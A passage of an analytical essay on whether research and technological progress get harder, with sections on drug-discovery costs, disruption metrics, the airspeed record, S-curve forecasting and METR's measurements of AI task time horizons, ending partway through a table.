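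"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, growth in yields per acre relative to research on seeds fell by about 5% a year. By its narrowest measure, research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. For medicine, the paper compares the years of life saved from a disease with the number of publications on it. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight to just over one, though research productivity had risen in the decade before that. Counting trials is also an uncertain way to measure research, since later treatments may owe a lot to earlier trials.

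The yearly decline in research productivity depends on both how much harder each advance is than the last and how quickly advances are made. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, 7% a year against 5%, but difficulty rose much less with each doubling for chips. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling needed only around 15% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, β is about 3.1, and each doubling of productivity needs nearly nine times as many researchers as the one before. With a fixed workforce, the gap ratio would be 1.15 for chips and almost 9 for the economy.

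| | Research effort | Research productivity | β, if λ = 1 | Gap ratio with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, from the 1930s | 23 times | −5% a year | 3.1 | about 8.6 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18 times | −7% a year | 0.2 | 1.15 |

The difference depends partly on the unit of measurement. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make it twice as valuable to its owner. If value rises only with the square root of the number of transistors, β doubles to 0.4, still far below 3.1. If λ is below 1, because researchers get in each other's way, both values of β are proportionally smaller.

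Clancy, who reviews this evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, thinks the paper became famous more for showing that improvements need ever more research in many different fields than for its test of growth theory. However, the sample leans towards mature products, because economists can only measure a forty-year decline in research productivity for a product that people have been improving in the same way for that long.

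Researchers may instead move on to new topics before the old ones are exhausted. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. Topics tended to gain a growing share of publications, peak and then slowly decline, while the field's total output kept growing. If technology follows the same pattern, advances could get harder within every topic without getting harder overall. But article counts don't measure whether newer topics yield as much as older ones did. Figures for the whole American economy, which include new industries as well as old, also show a steep fall in research productivity.

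### More money for each new drug

Pharmaceutical research has one of the longest records of research productivity. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* describes the same trend as a halving every nine years. Scannell and his co-authors called the decline Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

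American regulators still approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, and the annual number has roughly doubled since, while the cost of developing each drug rose sharply. This is a clear case of growing effort hiding a fall in research productivity.

One reason Scannell gives for the fall is that new drugs must compete with older ones for the same condition, which has little to do with a shortage of ideas. When a drug's patent expires, its price often drops to around a tenth of what it was, but the drug works as well as before. More than 90% of American prescriptions are now for such generics, compared with about a third in 1994. On this account, medicine gets harder to improve because research moves to conditions such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where the methods that worked before have mostly failed.

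He also blames the tests that companies use to choose drugs before trying them on patients. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure were good predictors, so they led to good drugs, which became cheap generics and left little reason to use those tests again. The diseases that remain commercially attractive are those with poor tests. Screening many more candidates helps little if the test ranks them badly, which would explain why new drugs became more expensive between 1950 and 2010 even though DNA sequencing and several other laboratory tools became thousands of times cheaper or faster.

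The long decline stopped around 2010, when genetics began to help companies match drugs to patients. But many of the newer drugs are for rare diseases and have fewer potential patients, so a drug approval now represents less progress than it used to. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug firms and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that a novel drug costs over $3.5 billion and concludes that a lasting recovery "remains elusive", mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

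Financial returns have improved since then. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large companies' expected return on drug research recovered to 7.0% in 2025. But a single family of drugs for obesity and diabetes accounts for most of that return. Without those drugs, Deloitte calculates a return of 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before. Most new drugs earn little, so one very successful family can raise the average considerably.

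### Harder to find ideas, or harder to grow

Bloom and colleagues measured growth and inferred the production of ideas from it, which works only if ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first circulated in 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether research still produced patents and whether patents were still associated with growth. They matched American patents to confidential census records on nearly all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

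Their data show the same overall pattern as Bloom's. Research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed about flat. But patents per research dollar rose by about half. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

Earlier economists found that patents per researcher were falling, and Fort and colleagues can explain why. Much of the earlier work studied manufacturers or firms listed on the stock market. Among listed firms, patents per research dollar did end lower than they began, but invention had moved away from the kinds of firms being studied. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

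The second link held up too. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and the relationship was strongest in the later years. But the growth that firms shared regardless of their own patents weakened, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, but they haven't shown that. Their estimates are correlations, and patents leave out inventions that companies keep secret or can't patent.

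The evidence for the first link is also more mixed than the title suggests. In 18 comparisons, Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents firms produced in each period after allowing for research effort, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. One of those two is the most obvious comparison, between ordinary patents and research spending, and they accept that this result gives some support to the view that such patents are getting harder to find.

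A larger difficulty in comparing their results with Bloom's is that the two groups define research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues divide the *percentage* growth of technology by research effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the *number* of new patents by it. In the research equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is δ·A^(1−β) when λ is 1. If β is between 0 and 1, this number rises as technology advances, even though each researcher's percentage contribution falls. For example, if the stock of ideas tripled while new ideas per researcher rose by half, β would be about 0.63, and with a fixed workforce each doubling of technology would take 55% longer than the last. Rising patents per dollar are therefore good evidence against a β of 3 for patented ideas, but they can't show that β is zero.

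Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of Bloom's paper, questions why the percentage definition should be the benchmark for "harder". That is a fair question, given the evidence from Jones, López-Salido and Philippon that American productivity grows by a constant amount each year. But if the yearly gain has stayed constant since 1947 while the number of researchers has multiplied, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

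Part of the fall in productivity could also come from changes in who does research. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that as research expands, it draws in people less suited to it. Average productivity then falls until the workforce stops changing.

Each doubling of output takes longer whether inventors run out of ideas or firms fail to use them, but the remedy depends on the cause. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the economy needs many more researchers, human or artificial, if Bloom and colleagues are right, but that adding them might leave the real obstacle in place if Fort and colleagues are right. (Goldschlag works for the group.) An essay in Asterisk magazine makes the related case that ideas may have become harder to sell.

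### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

A count of patents gives trivial and great ones equal weight. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how far each new work changes its field, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper's score is close to 1 if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The score is close to −1 if they cite both, which suggests that the paper extended an existing line of research. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and scores for patents fell by about 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

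Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that faulty data had produced most of this decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper automatically gets the top score of 1. Older records lack references more often. As the records improve, there are fewer false top scores and the average falls, even if science itself doesn't change. Funk, Park and Leahey replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant, and large enough to matter, after they remove these papers.

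Other researchers have pointed to longer reference lists as a possible cause of the decline. The more works a later paper cites, the more likely it is to share a reference with the paper being scored, and each such overlap lowers the score. Some of the decline may therefore reflect how people write papers. Fort and colleagues identified breakthrough patents by their wording instead of their citations and didn't find a steady decline. The number of these patents surged with personal computers and the internet, fell sharply and then began to recover. Per research dollar, it ended above its starting level.

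The original figure of 90% looks much too large as a measure of decline in science itself, and whether there has been any decline is still disputed. Even Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed fairly stable while the amount of other work grew. If so, major advances still come about as often as before, but there is far more research for each one, much as with new drugs.

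### When the number of researchers stops growing

Research effort has grown much faster than population, because a rising share of people do research. That share can't rise forever. If the research workforce grew by 1% a year, roughly as fast as population has grown recently, technology in the earlier example, with β = 3, would grow by only 0.33% a year. It would take about 210 years to double instead of 50.

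World population is expected to peak this century, so the workforce may stop growing. If it does, technological growth would fall from 1.4% a year to 0.45% after 50 years and 0.27% after 100, when technology would be 1.7 times its present level.

A shrinking research workforce leads to a real plateau. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all the research they will ever do adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. Technology then approaches 1.7 times its present level and never passes it. In 2022, Charles Jones found that a declining population could end economic growth, even without any limit on what people could in principle invent.

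The change would affect single technologies very differently. With a β of 0.2, a fixed workforce of chip researchers would need about 2.1 years for the next doubling instead of 2, but the tenth doubling after that one would take four times as long. Physical limits might stop the doublings before then.

Adding researchers can postpone the slowdown. Many people with the talent for research never get the chance to do it, especially in poor countries, and AI may add researchers even if the population doesn't grow. But if β is 3, a one-time tenfold increase in researchers would eventually make technology only a little more than twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

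## When a technology levels off, does progress stop, and can the moment be foreseen?

Jet aircraft stopped getting faster half a century ago. On 28 July 1976 two American officers, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan, flew an SR-71 Blackbird spy plane over a straight course in California at an average of 3,529.56 km/h. The figure comes from FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, an entry in the archive of the world federation that certifies flying records. The record still stood on its fortieth anniversary, when FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) recalled the flight, and nobody has beaten it in the ten years since. (The federation has retired the entry, but only because it changed its record classes.)

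The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. The table shows how long each doubling took from there.

| Official record reaches | Year | Years for the doubling | Gap ratio | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 km/h | 1910 | 3.7 | | Propeller |
| 165 km/h | 1912 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Propeller |
| 330 km/h | 1921 | 9.6 | 5.8 | Propeller |
| 661 km/h | 1933 | 11.5 | 1.2 | Propeller |
| 1,321 km/h | 1955 | 22.4 | 1.9 | Turbojet |
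| 2,643 km/h | 1962 | 6.9 | 0.3 | Turbojet |
| 5,285 km/h | not yet | over 64 | over 9 | |

In 1955 a plateau looked likely, because three doublings in a row had each taken longer than the one before. The next doubling took only seven years, so in 1962 the gap ratio suggested acceleration, but there has been no doubling since.

The speed of propeller planes leveled off. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and the fastest one since has been only about 13% faster in level flight. The overall record kept rising because jets replaced propellers. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander counts three or four such generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. He identifies the last as the ramjet, which uses the plane's own speed to compress incoming air. The federation lists the Blackbird's engine as a turbojet,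 though at top speed it worked partly like a ramjet.

Alexander thinks the record stopped because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The speed of the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, supports this. It reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, so a crewed aircraft could physically fly twice as fast as the Blackbird. An engineer who knew the limits of jet engines could have estimated where the record would stop, but only by also predicting that no government would pay for a successor.

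### A new technology for each old one

Ray Kurzweil treats replacements like the jet engine as a general rule. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one approaches its limit, the pressure to find another grows and a new technology takes over, so the wider trend continues. He also expects each generation of tools to speed up work on the next.

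Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law described only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

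A series of S-curves can produce any of the long-run shapes. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and one arrives every 20 years. The best available performance then doubles every six years on average, so growth is roughly exponential. If the waits shrink to 10 years and then 5, growth is hyperexponential, and if they lengthen to 40 and then 80, it slows down. The essay *All exponentials are eventually s curves* describes long-run growth as a stack of S-curves, as Kurzweil does, but concludes that people will eventually run out of new curves. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy set a limit, but expects it to affect growth only after this century.

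Kurzweil's mathematics depends on an assumption about research. He makes computing power per dollar proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power times N, the money spent on computing. Together these give

(dW/dt)/W = c·N

where c is a constant. With steady spending, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge does too. That makes W a double exponential, which never reaches a singularity. (The formula Kurzweil prints at the end simplifies to exp(c·t²), which doesn't either.)

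This is the research equation with β = 0, where advances never get harder. Research on chips has a β of about 0.2, and with any β above zero, exponentially growing effort eventually leads to ordinary exponential growth. So even if a successor always turns up, progress speeds up forever only if difficulty doesn't rise or if effort grows faster than exponentially.

Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 2000 dollars, and performed about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations a second. That fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 240, or about 30 if the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI counts. Measured from Kurzweil's own figure for 2000, computing per dollar had doubled every 1.3 to 1.5 years. Growth was still very fast, but the doubling time had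 stopped getting shorter, whereas his formula has it falling from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 by 2023.

### A century of information technology

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested more carefully the claim that doubling times shrink. They measured how much information people could store in a given volume, how fast they could send it and how fast they could process it, plus each of these per dollar. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. Storage ran from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks, so the data covered several changes of technology. The researchers kept only record performances.

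They fitted a curve that could be exponential, faster or slower, depending on one number. The curve solves the general growth equation from the first section, so in effect they estimated b. They also allowed for the tendency of a technology that is ahead of its trend one year to be ahead the next year too. If an analyst treats such points as independent, a long lucky run can look like a change in the trend. With this allowance, b was still above zero by a statistically significant margin for all six measures, which means that the doubling times had been getting shorter.

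On the hyperbola, the doubling time falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues then tried a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and a curve with two exponential stretches and a break between them, a smaller version of Hanson's modes of economic growth. They scored each fit on its closeness to the data, with a penalty for extra adjustable numbers. The two-stretch curve scored better than the hyperbola on five of six measures, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to show which curve was best. All three ran close together through the historical data and diverged sharply afterwards.

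Unlike in the other two curves, growth in the two-stretch curve doesn't accelerate after the break. So a century of data ruled out a constant growth rate over the whole period but couldn't show whether growth was still accelerating at the end.

Whether progress appears to level off also depends on what is measured. A graph of punch-card storage would have flattened long ago, while storage in general kept improving because other devices took over. Measuring a function instead of a device therefore makes a plateau less likely, though airspeed is also a function and it stopped increasing. People study information technology because it improved so quickly, so its record is a poor guide to how often new technologies take over in other fields.

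### Why early data can't show the ceiling

A forecaster who expects an S-curve needs to know its ceiling, K. Written out in full, the logistic curve is

x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is very nearly

x ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ appear only in the product K·e^(−r·t₀). If K doubles and t₀ moves later by one doubling time, the product stays the same, and so does that part of the curve. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later equally well.

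Suppose something now measures 1 and has been doubling every year. It will reach its inflection point in 6.6 years if its ceiling is 100, and in 13.3 years if its ceiling is 10,000. Today's growth rate is 1% below its starting value in the first case and 0.01% below it in the second, so telling the two cases apart now would take very precise measurements.

Measurements of AI are nowhere near that precise. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When a model solves many of the longest tasks in METR's set, few tasks remain that could show its upper limit. METR also explains that if you fit a logistic curve using only data from its left side, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes."

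The ceiling is easier to estimate after the inflection point, because half of the rise is already in the data. Before then, the estimate has to come from information other than the curve. In an epidemic, for example, doctors can work out the ceiling from the number of people who can still catch the disease.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and estimated that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had concluded that growth was exponential, doubling about every seven months, and that any inflection was far away.

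The paper supports this with each curve's mean squared error, which measures how far the curve was from the data. The square root of that error gives the typical size of a miss, here in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to get right | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Time horizons in minutes | 5 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the time horizons | 18 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Models' success on each task | 14 |
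| Two-part model with flexible curves | Models' success on each task | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Models' success on each task | 54 |

The S-curve is the only curve in the table that was fitted to minimize errors in minutes, so its apparent clear lead may be misleading. METR fitted its curve using logarithms, to keep percentage errors small.

Fitting a curve in minutes gives weight to different models than fitting it in logarithms. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at one minute, 30 times too long, and GPT-5 20% too high. In minutes, the GPT-5 error counts about 800 times as much as the GPT-2 error, while in logarithms the GPT-2 error counts about 350 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a few recent points that happen to lie in a straight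 line can produce an inflection. A fit in logarithms uses the whole record, but a real slowdown at the end has less influence on it.

Fitting the logarithms of time horizons suits these data better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. For an estimate of 12 hours, for example, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the newest measurements, which are the least certain.

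The table has another sign that the comparison is unfair. The two-part model with exponentials can reproduce a single exponential if its second part shrinks to nothing, so it should never fit worse than METR's curve by the same standard. Yet its error is three times as large. At least part of the difference must come from how the researchers fitted the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more adjustable numbers. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, as METR had.

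To explain why progress might slow, they divide a model's ability into a base, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024. They treat each as an S-curve and multiply the two to get total ability. In their fit, the base passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this view, gains in reasoning began just as the base was slowing and hid that slowdown. Without another breakthrough, they argue, total ability will level off.

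A theorem in the paper shows what happens when several S-curves multiply. It takes k of them, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points spaced evenly, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Before the first inflection, all k components grow together and f rises like e^(kx). Between the first inflection and the last, it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

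and after the last one it levels off. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates. With three components, it falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. If a doubling takes one month at first, it later takes a month and a half, then three months, and then no further doubling comes.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as exponential growth with a shrinking base. That would make each doubling take longer than the last, but AI time horizons have shown the opposite. The horizons' doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four months. The theorem can't produce shorter doublings because all its components grow at full speed from the start. The fitted two-part model can, because reasoning adds almost nothing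 until it takes off. The theorem's plateau follows from the assumption that nobody will add another component. Whether that assumption is true is the main question, which the researchers leave to others.

They also said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to offer an alternative. The later conference version, *Position*, is bolder, and its title drops the question mark to state that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

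### What the next models showed

The paper gives no figure for the S-curve's ceiling, but its numbers imply that the ceiling is below about 5.2 hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point, when the curve was already above half. A typical miss of 5 minutes over 15 models means that no single model can be more than about 20 minutes off, so the curve's value for GPT-5 is at most 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the ceiling is less than twice that.

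Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on METR's page on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a calculation error in March, and by April the figure was about 12 hours. Some of the gap between 12 hours and the fitted ceiling comes from a change METR (2026) made to its task set in January, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. The same increase would raise the ceiling to about 8 hours. Since the interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, its result alone didn't prove the ceiling wrong.

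Later models passed the adjusted ceiling. In November, METR published results from a task set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A forty-hour work week is five times the adjusted ceiling.

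The two-part model did little better. It matched METR's old trend until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have raised the figure from GPT-5's level to around 7 hours. Both parts were past their inflection points by then, so each could at most double again. That puts the model's ceiling at no more than 28 hours, and probably much lower.

The new set includes tasks whose length METR estimated without having people complete them, so the one-week figure is rough. The set also favours tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's figures for real work inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Slower growth on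 messy work is a reason to ask which kind of task a forecast of a bend refers to, though it isn't a plateau.

### Forecasts that called the bend too early

In an essay published in May 2026, Alexander replies to people who answer any rising AI graph by pointing out that exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but objects that forecasters tend to assume the slowdown is starting just as they happen to be looking.

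He gives the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that steady declines in countries' birth rates would soon ease. The decline may finally have stopped in South Korea, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake with solar power. Each year it expected new installations to level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. He ranks Ge and colleagues first because the next model released was far above their curve.

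These are good examples of a real mistake, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed. A list of correctly predicted plateaus would look just as convincing, and neither list would show how often people predict a plateau too early.

Extrapolation can also go badly wrong. Between 1945 and 1965 the official airspeed record rose from 976 to 3,331 km/h, doubling about every 11 years. Extending that trend to the present gives about 160,000 km/h, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The record has risen by only 6% since then. A sceptic who predicted an imminent plateau in 1965 would have been right, but would have had no better data than the optimists.

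### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander prefers to forecast a trend from its causes, which for AI would include the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. He recommends Lindy's law to anyone who claims to know nothing about the causes. Under this rule of thumb, something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old. The rule then gives an even chance that it lasts at least another seven years, and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

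The 22% comes from assuming that people come across a trend at a random point in its life. If a seven-year-old trend has less than two years left, more than seven-ninths of its life is over. A random moment falls in the last two-ninths of a life with a probability of 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend that has lasted T years ends within the next t years with probability

t / (T + t)

Under this distribution, a seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. The mean remaining life is infinite, so the seven years that Alexander calls an average are actually the median.

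The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible starting date, which would lower the chance to 18%. If reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024, as Ge and colleagues suggest, that trend was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance was about 55%. The rule can't show which date is right, so it can't settle disagreements about whether AI has had one trend or two.

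Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, so his 22% covers acceleration as well as slowdown. If the doubling time of AI time horizons has already fallen from seven months to four, the old trend has ended in faster growth rather than the slowdown sceptics expected.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is doubtful too, because people tend to notice a trend when it has become large enough to affect them, which may be late. Many things also become more likely to end as they get older. Lindy's law would give an 80-year-old an even chance of living to 160, but we know that people don't live that long. AI scaling may also become more likely to end the longer it continues, since spending on data centres can't outgrow the economy for long.

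Lindy's law can do badly, as the acceleration of world population shows. By 1960, when von Foerster and his colleagues published their doomsday equation, each doubling had taken at most half as long as the last for about a thousand years. The rule would have put the chance of that pattern ending within ten years at about 1%, but population growth peaked in 1968. The rule did less badly on airspeed. In 1965 the official record had been rising for 58 years, and the rule would have given about a one-in-six chance that the last improvement would come by 1976, as it did.

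Two failures chosen with hindsight don't refute a rule about probabilities, and Alexander's examples don't establish one either. A fair test would start from a list of trends compiled without knowing how they ended, and check how many ended within a given fraction of their age. Until someone runs such a test, Lindy's law is most useful as a check on confidence. Someone who is almost sure that a seven-year-old trend will end within two years should be able to name a cause.

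Knowing why a technology will level off doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of when, either. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 because he expected transistor parts to be only a few atoms wide by then. Chipmakers were still fitting more transistors onto chips after that date, though more slowly, and the parts were wider than he had expected.

### How many doublings are left

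Some limits apply to every technology at once. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years and be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nothing could leave it in that time without travelling much faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

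Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

One objection is that value can grow without more material, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, replies with a deliberately extreme example in which every atom in the galaxy is a person, and every second of each person's year is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he puts the number of seconds in a year ten times too high.) Another 1,200 years of growth at that rate would require each of those lives to be 20 billion times better still.

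He accepts that this isn't a proof, but it shows how strange the world would have to become for a familiar growth rate to last as long as farming has. The argument is stronger for energy and computing hardware, which need physical resources, than for economic value, which depends on what people are willing to pay.

Reaching the limit means growing 3 × 10^70-fold, which takes about 234 doublings. At 2% growth, each doubling takes about 35 years, so all 234 take about 8,200 years. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach such limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. Because growth is exponential, even a large error in the estimated limit changes these times only slightly. If the galaxy could support ten times as much as he assumes, growth at 2% could last only about 116 years longer.

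So the date of the final limit depends mostly on whether growth speeds up, which is what a forecaster wants to know in the first place. Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* describes a common reaction to his calculation: asking to hear about it again in a few thousand years. For this century, that reply is reasonable, because growth could slow down, explode or collapse long before anyone needed every atom in the galaxy. The official airspeed record, for example, stopped after a little over six doublings, even though the X-15 had already shown that a seventh was physically possible.

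## Has AI progress been exponential, or has it sped up?

AI progress has no official measure, but METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete, can be used instead. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but has doubled about every three or four months since 2024. That is a clear acceleration for software tasks. It is harder to say whether the pace changed once or is still rising. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace over the previous year.

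### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

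To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. For 21 tasks without such timings, METR's researchers used their own estimates.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

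probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% time horizon is

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

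A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that were unusually easy for AI would make every model's horizon too long but hardly change the slope. An exponential also fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, was further above the line than chance would easily explain, and they suggested that progress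 might have been faster since 2024.

### Shorter doublings since 2024

METR revised the task suite in January 2026. The new suite has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019, which uses the old results for models from before 2023, stayed at 196 days. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024.

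Part of the difference comes from the new tasks. They lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of several newer models, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new mix of tasks probably differs slightly in difficulty from the old one. But the acceleration also appears with the old tasks, which gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, a little over half the long-run figure.

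The fall in doubling time from 196 to 131 to 89 could reflect continued acceleration, but a single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same pattern. This is because the periods overlap, so every model released since 2024 also counts towards the longer periods.

Measuring the doubling time from one model to the next avoids the overlap, but the results are erratic. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, almost a year later, it doubled about every four months. Opus 4.6 then appeared to more than double it in ten weeks. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, and at its low end, 5 hours, the model would hardly have improved on Opus 4.5.

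### The 80% horizon

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that success half the time is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects the 99% horizon to show a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do.

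Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. The two horizons later diverged.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% divided by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
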